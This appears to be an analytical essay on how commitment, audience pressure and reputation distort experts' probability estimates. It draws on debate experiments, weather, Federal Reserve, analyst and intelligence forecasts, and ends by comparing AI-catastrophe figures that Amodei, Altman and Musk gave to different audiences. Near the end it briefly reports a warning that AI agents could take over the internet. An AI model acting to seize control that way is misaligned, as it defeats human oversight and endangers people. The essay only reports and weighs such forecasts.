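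Debaters also knew that their side had been assigned at random, so they had no reason to treat the assignment as evidence. Their beliefs shifted anyway, whereas Todorov's participants, who knew they were tailoring a description of a person, kept their impressions of that person unchanged. One difference is that the debaters had to find reasons for their side, and on average they came up with almost one more argument for it than against it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Shared reality with the audience cannot be the whole explanation, because the shift appeared before the debaters had addressed anyone except, presumably, their team-mates.

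Preparing a case may therefore be enough to change someone's belief, whatever the audience thinks. A researcher who spends a week collecting arguments that AI is dangerous, or that it is not, will probably know more arguments on that side afterwards. To correct for this, she would have to remember that she went looking for them.

### Writing against one's own view

Unlike debaters, who know that the debate is a game, participants in experiments on *induced compliance* are asked to argue against their own opinion in a situation they take to be real. Psychologists have used these experiments since the 1950s to test the theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory predicts that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own view will change their attitudes more than people who are instructed to write it. Those under instruction have an excuse, so they should feel little of the discomfort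 that, according to the theory, leads people to change their attitudes.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. The study was modelled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had 30 participants and reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In most of the laboratories, researchers told students that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted arguments in favour.

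The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. The experimenter reminded the first group that they could refuse, then had them write arguments for the rise. The second group wrote the same arguments but were simply told to start. The third group were also free to refuse, but their task was to suggest other topics for future committees to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write. Afterwards they rated their support for the policy from 1 to 9, as most had already done in a survey at least a week earlier.

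| Task | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argue for the policy, under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Write about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who were free to refuse did feel freer, but this freedom made no detectable difference to their attitudes. The study was large enough that free choice is unlikely to have increased support for the policy by much more than 0.1 standard deviations. Writing the arguments did affect attitudes. Students who chose to argue for the policy supported it 0.26 standard deviations more than those who chose to write about something else. However, they moved only from strong opposition to slightly weaker opposition, and opposition weakened about half as much among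 students who had only heard that the university was considering the policy.

Vaidis and colleagues think that dissonance might still explain the effect of writing, since students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the others. But the students who felt the most discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy, when they should have been more favourable if discomfort had changed their minds. This is not decisive, because the students who most disliked the policy would also have found it most uncomfortable to defend. Self-persuasion is still the simpler explanation, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing.

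In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) answered several commentaries by arguing that the older literature on dissonance has pervasive weaknesses, including samples too small for the effects reported. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, such as studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and groups that believed in a prophecy.

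Students who were free to refuse also agreed aloud to do the task and signed a form about releasing their arguments to the committee, but their attitudes shifted no more than those of students who had no choice. An employee who reassures investors about AI because her manager told her to might therefore persuade herself as much as a colleague who volunteered.

### Sticking to a first estimate

The debaters and essay writers in these experiments argued for views they had been assigned. An expert who states a probability is usually committing herself to her own estimate, so the question is how she responds to later evidence.

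In the classic experiment, published by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in 1955, participants judged the lengths of lines while other people unanimously gave wrong answers. Before learning the others' answers, some participants recorded their own on a sheet they would throw away, on a child's pad that wipes clean when the page is lifted, or on a sheet they signed and handed in. Participants who recorded nothing gave in to the group most often, followed by those who used the erasable pad and then those who wrote on paper. Signing the sheet and handing it in did not clearly reduce conformity further, so putting an answer on paper seems to have mattered more than making it public.

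Commitment improved judgments in that experiment because participants' first answers were usually right and the group was wrong. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) studied the opposite case, in which the later information was better than the first guess. Participants estimated a quantity and earned more for accuracy. Some gave a first estimate without knowing that they would then receive valuable information about the answer and could revise freely. Others received the same information without giving a first estimate. Those who had committed gave final estimates that were further from the information, and they earned less as a result.

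Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, confirm that people who write down an initial estimate before getting more information end up with substantially less accurate beliefs. They attribute this mainly to an internal desire to be consistent. If they are right, an expert might become attached to an estimate of 10% just by writing it in her own notes, even without an audience.

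A person has some reason to give weight to her own estimate, since she may know something that the new information leaves out. But that cannot justify the behaviour in these experiments, because people who held on to their first estimates became less accurate. Anchoring, the pull of any number a person has recently considered, is a more serious alternative explanation. Falk and Zimmermann reply that anchoring studies use random numbers, while their participants responded to their own earlier statements. But a person's own estimate could still act as an anchor. Which explanation is correct may not matter much for an expert's later accuracy. It matters more for the remedy, because a desire for consistency should weaken if changing one's mind becomes respectable, while anchoring presumably will not.

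### When changing one's mind looks weak

The 2011 paper also explains why an expert might repeat a figure that she no longer believes. In its model, some people know from the start which of two answers is right for them, and others are unsure and rely on imperfect evidence. Those who know never change their answer, so anyone who changes hers reveals that she was unsure.

Suppose a witness has told a committee that a technology is safe, on evidence that is right 60% of the time. Later she receives new evidence, right 75% of the time, that it is dangerous. Starting from even odds, she should now put the probability that it is safe at

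0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 1/3.

"Dangerous" is now twice as likely as "safe" to be the right answer, so repeating "safe" lowers her chance of being right from 2/3 to 1/3. But if she switches, the committee will be certain that she was unsure all along. If its members had thought there was a 50% chance that she knew, that chance falls to zero. She will repeat "safe" if having the committee fully convinced that she knew matters to her at least two-thirds as much as being right, because 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3.

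She has more reason to change her answer when the new evidence is stronger. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, the probability of safety falls to 1/7, and she will repeat her answer only if she values that reputation at least about 1.4 times as much as being right. The model therefore predicts that speakers will ignore contrary evidence when it is weak and change their answers when it is strong.

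In this equilibrium, every witness repeats herself, so doing so keeps her from looking bad but doesn't raise the committee's opinion of her. The model also assumes that the best-informed people were certain from the beginning, which is a poor description of AI risk. If the most able experts are the ones who learn fastest, a change of mind could be a sign of ability. How much an expert loses by revising depends on whether her listeners think the best experts were certain from the beginning or learn fastest.

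Experimental evidence suggests that people reward consistency. Falk and Zimmermann showed some participants how two others had answered a series of estimation tasks and had them choose one of the two for a further task. Those who gave more consistent estimates were more likely to be chosen. Participants seemed to anticipate this, because their estimates were more consistent than those of a control group who could not be chosen. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* reports that consistency in such a task does go with skill. That makes the pressure to be consistent harder to remove, because an expert who often revises her estimate may look less competent even to listeners who are judging her sensibly.

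An early statement can also commit a person to later actions. In another experiment, Falk and Zimmermann led people to make a biased statement that required little of them, then gave them a related decision about helping others. These people decided differently from people who had made no statement. By the same mechanism, a researcher who exaggerates her worry to please a podcast host might find it awkward to refuse if he later asks her to sign an open letter.

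### Public and private self-portraits

Dianne Tice compared public and private statements more directly in 1992, although she studied people's beliefs about themselves. She had participants present themselves as having a certain trait, such as emotional stability, either anonymously or to an audience that could identify them. Those who did so publicly later shifted their descriptions of themselves further toward that trait than those who did so anonymously. Gonzales and Hancock reported a similar result in 2008 for people who presented themselves as extraverted or introverted, either on a public blog or in a private document.

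These findings do not fit well with Deutsch and Gerard's, in which people held to judgments written on a discarded sheet of paper about as firmly as to those on a signed one. The difference in what people were judging may explain this. People partly learn what they are like from how others see them, so an audience provides evidence about a person's character but not about the length of a line. An estimate of AI risk resembles a judgment of length in this respect, because a stranger's hearing the figure does not make it more likely to be true. But some experts' public identity depends on their estimates. If someone known as "the researcher who says 50%" moved to 15%, she would be changing her account of herself as well as her forecast.

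It would be unwise to rely much on the effect sizes from Tice's experiments and the blog study. These studies were far smaller than the replication led by Vaidis, which did not reproduce another well-known finding about public advocacy.

### What slow revision does to a forecast

Suppose an expert has publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and that this was her honest view. She then sees evidence that is three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't (a *likelihood ratio* of 3). Her odds should triple, raising her estimate to 25%, a shift of 1.10 in log-odds. If attachment to her earlier figure makes her take only half that shift, her estimate rises to about 16%.

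The shortfall grows if she meets more evidence of the same strength and reacts to each piece in the same way:

| Independent pieces of evidence | Full revision | Half as far in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 37% |

She needs two pieces of evidence to reach the estimate that one should have produced. Similarly, reassuring evidence of equal strength should lower her estimate from 10% to 3.6%, but she would lower it only to about 6%. Commitment therefore keeps estimates closer to whichever figure the speaker gave first, whether high or low.

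That makes audience tuning more harmful, because a shaded figure can keep affecting the expert's estimate after the reason for shading it has gone. If she believed the probability was 20% but said 10% to suit a sceptical committee, she should still believe 43% after the same evidence. But if she has come to treat the 10% as her own view and moves only half as far from it as the evidence warrants, she ends up at 16%, below even her original belief.

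The half is only an illustration, because these experiments do not establish a fraction for experts. Real revisions may not follow the smooth pattern in the table either. A speaker who is only protecting her reputation could update her private credence in full but keep saying 10% until the gap between the two became too uncomfortable, then announce a much higher figure all at once. Reputation protection would explain a long period at one figure followed by a sudden jump better than a real failure to learn would, although one dramatic piece of evidence could produce the same record.

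### How close the experiments come to an interview

An expert who gives a probability in an interview is publicly stating her own view, and she is not paid for accuracy. She may encounter new evidence months later. The experiments reproduce different parts of this situation.

| Experiment | Whose position? | Who would see it? | Payment for accurate beliefs? | Delay before the last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
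| Schwardmann and colleagues | Assigned at random | Opponents and adjudicators | Yes | Up to a day |
| Vaidis and colleagues | Assigned, against most people's own view | Supposedly a university committee | No | Minutes |
| Deutsch and Gerard | Their own | Nobody, or the experimenter | No | Same session |
| Falk and Zimmermann, commitment experiment | Their own | The experimenter | Yes | Same session |
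| Tice | Assigned | An audience, or nobody who could identify them | No | Same session |

Falk and Zimmermann's commitment experiment comes closest to the situation of an expert who gives a public estimate of AI risk, because its participants gave a number they had worked out themselves and then received information that should have changed it. The debates are a better model for an expert who defends one side on a panel, and the debaters at least had long practice in arguing before an audience.

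Even the closest experiment differs from experts' public forecasting in several ways. Its participants were not specialists. They were paid for accuracy and could expect to find out whether they were right, both of which should have made them readier to revise than someone forecasting extinction. But they had only just written down their first estimates. An expert may barely remember a figure she gave six months earlier, and her attachment to it could fade, or a journalist may renew it by quoting the figure back to her every few weeks. An hour-long experiment cannot show which is more common, though the records of stock analysts who hold to their published forecasts cover longer periods.

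## Forecasters whose public figures can be checked

Weather forecasters, stock analysts and central bankers publish numerical forecasts year after year, and researchers can check many of them against what happened. These records can show whether a group's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. They are weaker evidence of why, because nobody assigned the forecasters to their audiences at random.

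### Overstated chances of rain

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, tested whether the large American broadcaster's stated probabilities of rain matched how often it rained. Every day from November 2004 to January 2006, they copied the forecasts for 42 places from its website, collecting 169,163 forecasts. They then used rainfall records from nearby stations to count how often it rained at each stated probability.

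The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day on 4,930 occasions. It rained on about 271 of them, or 5.5%, compared with the 986 expected if the forecasts were accurate. If the forecasts had been both accurate and independent, the frequency would have fallen between 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 samples out of 100. They were not fully independent, since one storm can cross several cities, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The overstatement is 1.46 in log-odds, which is more than the difference between telling one audience 10% and another 25%.

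Forecasts from 40% to 90% were about right, so the channel was not simply adding a fixed amount to every forecast. Part of the same-day error may come from the method. Bickel and Kim excluded rain that fell before they collected the day's forecast, which would make the forecast look too high if it still covered the whole day. Next-day forecasts don't have this problem, but they were also unreliable at 20% and below, and on average they overstated the chance of rain by 3.4 percentage points.

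One possible explanation is that forecasters lose viewers when it rains unexpectedly. Someone who gets soaked after hearing "5%" will be angry, while someone who hears "20%" and carries an umbrella for nothing will hardly notice. A forecaster who wants to keep both viewers should therefore raise small probabilities and leave large ones alone, which roughly matches the data. The forecaster would then be adjusting to what listeners dislike, regardless of what they believe about the weather.

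Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters edited a verbal description rather than the percentages, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the percentages as little as possible to fit the new words. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same forecast. This would also explain why the channel said 10% only half as often as 20%.

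Computers produced the forecasts for seven to nine days ahead with almost no human editing. The eight-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 5.2 points on average, as much as the same-day ones, and nearly a quarter of them were exactly 60%. These faults can be explained without supposing that forecasters feared angry viewers. The human forecasters made the forecasts for nearer days far more accurate overall, even though they introduced the error at the low end.

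A larger study gives a further reason to doubt the story about viewers. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected about 4.5 million of the channel's forecasts for 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The average overstatement had disappeared. Forecasts were 0.8 points too low in the cool half of the year and 1.2 points too low in the warm half. For the next day, the pattern across the seasons had reversed:

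| Average error of next-day forecasts | 2004–2006 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| October to March | 1.4 points too high | 3.2 points too high |
| April to September | 6.4 points too high | 0.6 points too high |

A change in tools or procedures explains the reversal better than viewers' preferences do. The first study's results could have been read as the channel being most cautious in summer, when rain spoils more plans, but viewers presumably disliked spoiled plans just as much four years later. However, the two studies covered different places and collected forecasts at different times of day, and the second did not examine same-day forecasts.

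A small average error can also hide larger errors that cancel out. In California and Nevada, Bickel and colleagues matched 193,845 of the channel's forecasts with the weather that followed:

| Forecast | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 4% | 11% | 16% | 34% | 48% | 50% | 46% | 79% | 86% | 90% | 97% |

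In the later study, a forecast of 20% was only slightly too high. The least accurate figure was 60%, which the computers in the earlier study had often produced for days far ahead.

The National Weather Service also forecasts for the public, and its figures were too low by 3.2 points in the cool season and 4.5 in the warm one. However, it does not display a chance of 0% and seldom displays 10%, and some of the apparent understatement arises because the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

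Calibration is a good test for tuning that consistently shifts an expert's probabilities in one direction. If she regularly says 20% when she believes 10%, and her beliefs are accurate, her forecasts will be too high, and about a hundred of them are enough for the expected gap to stand out from chance. The test misses an expert who raises her figures for one audience and lowers them for another, unless someone sorts the forecasts by audience. It also misses an expert who withholds what she knows. It rained on about 21% of days in Bickel and Kim's data, so a forecaster who said 21% every day would have been well calibrated, even if she knew that rain was much more likely on some days than on others.

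### The Federal Reserve loses its privacy

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its twelve voters are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the president of its New York bank and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents in rotation. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then to publish all future ones with a five-year delay.

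Researchers can therefore compare what FOMC members said when they thought only colleagues would hear with what they said once they knew outsiders would read it. Colleagues were an audience too, but the audience changed on a known date, which rarely happens, and members were recommending a number. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reports that Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

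Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the change as a test. They examined 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, all under Greenspan, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with his proposals on both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning about future changes. They had already reported both results in a 2004 working paper.

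Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give the raw counts from Meade's data for the 32 meetings in the four years before 1993 and the 32 in the four years after:

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions voiced | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with the chairman's proposal | 48 | 27 |
| Governors among them | 17 | 5 |
| Regional bank presidents among them | 31 | 22 |
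| Voted against the proposal | 35 | 13 |
| Disagreed aloud but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Swank and colleagues also see speech and votes converging, because fewer members argued against a proposal and then voted for it. But that number fell because fewer members objected, and the share of objectors who then voted for the proposal hardly changed (27 of 48 before and 16 of 27 after).

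The committee published its votes both before and after 1993, so the new policy did not change who could see them. Yet votes against the chairman fell by 63%, more than spoken disagreement did. Dissent may have fallen for reasons other than fear of the transcript, such as Greenspan's growing authority, a calmer economy or the departure of a few stubborn members.

Swank and colleagues offer another explanation, that members still said what they thought but did so in discussions that were not taped. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings to make sure of their votes, and later set out his views at a board meeting the day before. The regional presidents did not attend these discussions. This fits the counts well, since disagreement fell by 71% among governors and only 29% among presidents. It would also explain the fall in dissenting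 votes.

They also checked whether monetary policy had simply become less controversial. The committee changed its interest rate five times in the earlier period and ten times in the later one. Seven of the later changes were increases, some of which annoyed the Clinton administration. These facts make an easy consensus less likely but don't rule it out, because members can agree on an increase that politicians dislike.

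The chair's power is another reason for unity. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) uses it to explain why a committee with persistent disagreements so often presents a united front. The chair's power explains why open dissent was rare throughout, but it explains the fall in dissent only if Greenspan became more powerful at about the time the transcripts came out.

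### Better prepared and more agreeable

Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared newer members of the committee with experienced ones to separate the effect of the transcripts from other changes in those years. Both groups faced the same economy and the same chairman, but newcomers have more reputation left to build and should react more strongly to having their words read. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the transcripts' words into topics, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately.

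In the first part, members discuss the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. After the change, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics there than experienced members did, which suggests they had prepared more. In the second part, members discuss what to do about interest rates, and the conversation is more spontaneous. There the newer members interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language of dissent.

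These findings do not conflict, because how hard a member prepares and whether she voices disagreement are separate decisions. Suppose a committee must choose between two policies, and the chairman and one member form their views independently. The chairman is right 70% of the time. Before publication, the member is right 65% of the time and always says what she thinks, so she contradicts him in 44% of meetings. After publication, she studies harder and is right 80% of the time, but in half the cases where she disagrees with him, she states his view instead of her own. She now contradicts him in only 19% of meetings, yet the view she states is right 75% of the time, up from 65%. Without the pressure to agree, it would have been right 80% of the time. The committee also learns less from her than it would from an independent member who was right 75% of the time, because she sometimes just repeats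 the chairman's view.

Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh the two effects by measuring whose topics other members later took up. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. However, influence over topics is an indirect measure, because a member can set the agenda without improving the decision.

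In the newest test, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) covered many more years, analysing 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They counted a disagreement when a member's preferred interest rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. After the change, the disagreement rate fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points among presidents.

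Before 1993, presidents tended to want higher rates than governors, and afterwards the two groups moved closer together. Iaryczower and colleagues think members were hiding their known leanings to look competent and unbiased, much as Morris's adviser avoids the answer a biased person would give. Relative to governors, presidents lowered their preferred rates by only about 0.06 percentage points, a quarter of the gap that counted as a disagreement.

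Presidents also became more responsive to unemployment in their own regions. In the model, a typical president in the later period has a 29% chance of disagreeing with the chair when regional unemployment is 3 points below the national rate, and almost no chance when it is 3.35 points above, because higher unemployment leads him to favour lower interest rates. The researchers found no reliable link when the meetings were private. If presidents care what people at home think of them, this is close to audience tuning in the strict sense, although they might also have started to prepare more thoroughly on their own regions.

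According to their model, concern for reputation made correct recommendations moderately more common overall. Publication improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms. But the model has to infer which recommendations were correct, because no measurement shows what the interest rate should have been. It also assumes that some members are experts who see the state of the economy perfectly. The evidence that disagreement fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that accuracy improved.

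### Analysts and economists who stand apart

A company's quarterly earnings are much easier to check than a decision about interest rates. In 2011, the economists John Beshears and Katherine Milkman published a study of stock analysts whose earnings forecasts were far from the consensus and turned out to be wrong. Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share this quarter, one says $1.30, and the company reports $0.90. Everyone should now lower their full-year forecast, including the analyst who said $1.30.

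Beshears and Milkman found that analysts in her position moved their full-year forecasts less in the direction of the news than analysts who had stayed near the consensus. Holding out made their forecasts less accurate on average, which suggests that they were not generally acting on better information. The study also found no sign that they gained financially from standing by an extreme view. Attachment to a published figure is therefore a plausible cause, consistent with the laboratory finding that people revise too little after writing down an estimate. But unlike the laboratory experiment, this study did not use random assignment, and people who make unusual forecasts may be stubborn to begin with.

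Concern for their reputations seems to discourage some analysts from departing from the consensus. Hansen and colleagues cite Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), who found that analysts with less than three years' experience stayed closer to the consensus than more experienced analysts did. One would expect this if newcomers are more easily forgiven for mistakes that everyone else made too.

Macroeconomic forecasters can have the opposite incentive, like the entrants in Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasting contests. In 1999, Laster, Bennett and Geoum analysed twenty years of American growth forecasts from a regular survey of professional forecasters. In their model, an employer pays its forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right. Suppose twenty forecasters compete to be named the year's best, and the most likely result, 2% growth, has a 40% chance.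 If all twenty forecast 2%, each has a 2% chance of winning. A forecaster who alone predicts 4%, which has only a 5% chance, has a 5% chance of winning outright.

The consensus was more accurate than almost any individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly made forecasts far from it. As the model predicts, the distance varied with the employer's industry and was greatest among forecasters whose firms had the most to gain from publicity. But forecasting firms may differ from banks or manufacturers in other ways. For instance, they might hire people with more confidence in their own models, who would stray from the consensus even if no newspaper printed their names.

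Economists gave figures that suited their employers even though they received regular feedback, because the feedback came with a prize for the single best forecast. A forecaster paid for her average accuracy over twenty years would have had a strong reason to stay near the consensus.

### Caution in intelligence and climate science

Intelligence analysts write for officials who may act on what they read and later blame the analysts. Tetlock and Mellers point out that American agencies were blamed both for failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for reporting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when it did not. An analyst who remembers both might well avoid definite statements.

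In a 2014 paper, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked an unusually large sample of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they judged likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they judged unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

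Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability may explain this. An analyst who expects sceptical readers to punish overstatement more than vagueness has a reason to move her figures toward 50%, especially when a minister is likely to act on them. The stronger effect on important questions fits this explanation. But the analysts seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, the safest range for somebody interested only in avoiding blame, so they seem to have wanted to be useful as well.

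The analysts could also have been underconfident for reasons unrelated to their readers. An analyst who never sees her forecasts scored has no way to discover that she is right more often than she believes, so she would be underconfident even in forecasts she kept private. This doesn't directly explain why the analysts were more underconfident on important questions, though those questions may have differed from the rest in ways the study could not measure.

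Once Mandel and Barnes had a record of how the forecasts turned out, they could largely correct the forecasts' underconfidence by moving each one further from 50%. If events that an agency calls 75% likely happen 90% of the time, a reader can learn to read its 75% as 90% without knowing whether the analysts were nervous about their audience or just too modest.

Climate scientists may lean toward caution for a related reason. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues compared earlier projections, particularly those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with later observations. They found more underestimates than overestimates of important changes and argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientists value restraint and that a dramatic claim looks unscientific to colleagues even when the evidence supports it. Critics had also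 accused the field of alarmism for years, which gave its members another reason to avoid sounding alarming.

This is the closest of these cases to public warnings about AI, but its evidence is the weakest. Brysse and her colleagues drew on fairly few projections, many of which depend on the same models and concern the same warming planet, so they provide much less independent evidence than forecasts for thousands of separate rainy days. A model can also underestimate a change because it leaves out something that scientists don't yet understand. The panel's 2007 report, for example, left future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets out of its ranges for sea-level rise because the science was too uncertain to put a number on them. Comparing those ranges with the actual sea level cannot show whether the omission was excessive caution or an honest statement of what the models could do.

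### How often each group finds out

| Who is forecasting | Wait for the outcome | How many similar cases | Reported direction of the error or shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Hours to nine days | Thousands a month | Too high for small chances of rain in 2004–2006, mostly gone later |
| Stock analysts | About three months | Four a year for each company | Toward their own earlier, out-of-line view |
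| Economists | About a year | One or a few a year | Away from the consensus where publicity pays |
| Central bankers | Months or years, and disputed | About eight meetings a year | Toward the chair |
| Intelligence analysts | Often months | Hundreds, if someone collects them | Toward the middle |
| Climate scientists | Years or decades | Few | Toward less alarming figures |
| Forecasters of an AI catastrophe | Up to decades | None | Unknown |

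Reputation models imply that slant should shrink as outcomes become easier to check. This table only mildly supports that idea. The Weather Channel's forecasters could see every day whether it had rained, yet in 2004–2006 their same-day "20%" was more than three times too high. Frequent outcomes are of little use if nobody compares them with the forecasts. The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from the website day by day. Without that record, an individual forecaster would have remembered the storms he missed but not the dry days that followed a "20%".

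Forecasters also have to lose something when they are wrong. Tetlock and Mellers describe how people game scoring systems once their rewards depend on the scores, for example by adding easy questions to raise their averages or by relabelling a failed forecast as "almost right". They also discuss self-defeating warnings, which look mistaken because officials acted on them and prevented the harm. A researcher whose high estimate persuades governments to regulate AI could face an extreme form of this problem, because the better her warning worked, the more mistaken it would look in 2036.

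The last column matters most for estimates of an AI catastrophe. The professions did not all shade their figures the same way, because each group's error reflects its own incentives and habits, and sometimes its software. A reader therefore cannot take a rough correction from them and apply it to AI researchers. The climate case suggests that AI researchers may be understating the danger, while the economists' record suggests that those who benefit from publicity may be giving figures that are too extreme in either direction. Nobody can settle which comparison is better by checking the AI estimates against outcomes, as Mandel and Barnes could with intelligence reports.

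A researcher's record on AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as how well a new system will perform on a test, could show whether she habitually exaggerates. Like forecasts of smaller AI harms, that record would be much weaker evidence about her figure for extinction. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were reliable at 60% but not at 20%. Similarly, a researcher who is careful about next year's test scores may still skew her extinction figure, which nobody will ever check.

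## What named people have told different audiences about AI risk

Anyone can at least check whether a speaker gives the same extinction figure to every audience. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI have described the worst outcomes of AI to enough different audiences to make a comparison worthwhile. The last column of the table lists sources for their original words.

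| Speaker and date | Audience | Event | Deadline | Figure | Original record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Senate subcommittee | AI threatens humanity as a whole | None | None | Written testimony |
| Amodei, October 2023 | Podcast of a venture capitalist | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | None | 10–25% | Recording |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Axios summit in Washington | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Recording |
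| Altman, February 2015 | Readers of his blog | End of humanity | None | None | Blog post |
| Altman, January 2023 | Venture capitalists and founders | "Lights out for all of us" | None | None | Recording |
| Altman, May 2023 | Senate subcommittee | Significant harm to the world | None | None | Hearing transcript |
| Musk, July 2017 | US state governors | End of human civilisation | None | None | Recording |
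| Musk, September 2023 | Reporters outside a closed Senate forum | AI kills everyone | None | None ("above zero", but low) | Press footage |
| Musk, October 2024 | Investors in Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | None | 10–20% | Recording |
| Musk, February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Annihilation | Unclear | 20% | Recording |

Only four of these ten statements contain a figure. Musk gave his two figures four months apart, and Amodei gave his nearly two years apart. Each man also worded the event differently the second time.

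### Amodei before senators and interviewers

In his written testimony to the Senate subcommittee, Amodei concentrated on the next two or three years. He saw a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He placed a threat to humanity as a whole at the extreme end of the longer-term risks and gave no probability for it. About ten weeks later, on The Logan Bartlett Show, he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, including both AI systems going wrong by themselves and people misusing them.

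New evidence is a poor explanation for the difference, because Amodei can hardly have gone from no estimate to that range in ten weeks. The two occasions probably called for different things. A podcast host wants a number, while senators wanted to know what to legislate about, and a danger two or three years away was more useful to them. But Amodei chose the contents of his written testimony and could have included the range. His testimony fits two motives for leaving it out. He may have thought senators would find it outlandish, which would be audience tuning, or he may have thought it would not help them write a law, in which case he was just answering the question they had.

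His later figure is harder to interpret. At the Washington summit, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". According to the Indian newspaper Mint, he meant outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse. That definition is at least as broad as the event he described on the podcast, and 25% was the top of his earlier range. Compared with the middle of that range, 17.5%, the new figure is 0.45 higher in log-odds. Two years of AI progress, rounding or the looser description could each explain that increase.

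He gave the higher figure at the summit, which drew people concerned with policy, and the lower one on the podcast, whose host invests in technology companies. An executive who inflated his estimate for investors would be expected to do the opposite. One pair of statements can't settle whether he did so, especially as investors also read news reports from Washington.

Press accounts often lose small differences in wording that matter here. Windows Central's *Prepare for a potential AI catastrophe* applies the same 25% to job losses and security risks. Amodei had separately forecast that up to half of white-collar jobs could vanish within one to five years. Anyone who compared the two press reports instead of the recording might conclude that he had described different dangers to different audiences.

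In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This warning shouldn't be compared with the 25%, because it gives no probability and concerns what AI will be able to do rather than what it will do. But it does have a deadline, so people will be able to judge it fairly soon, unlike the 25%.

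### Altman's words without numbers

Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This ranks the threat but doesn't estimate its probability. Someone who put the risk at 2% could agree if they thought every other threat was smaller. In *On AI Doom*, the blogger newellstreet quotes another Altman remark from 2015, that AI will "probably lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, "probably" means more than 50%, but the remark reads more like a quip than an estimate.

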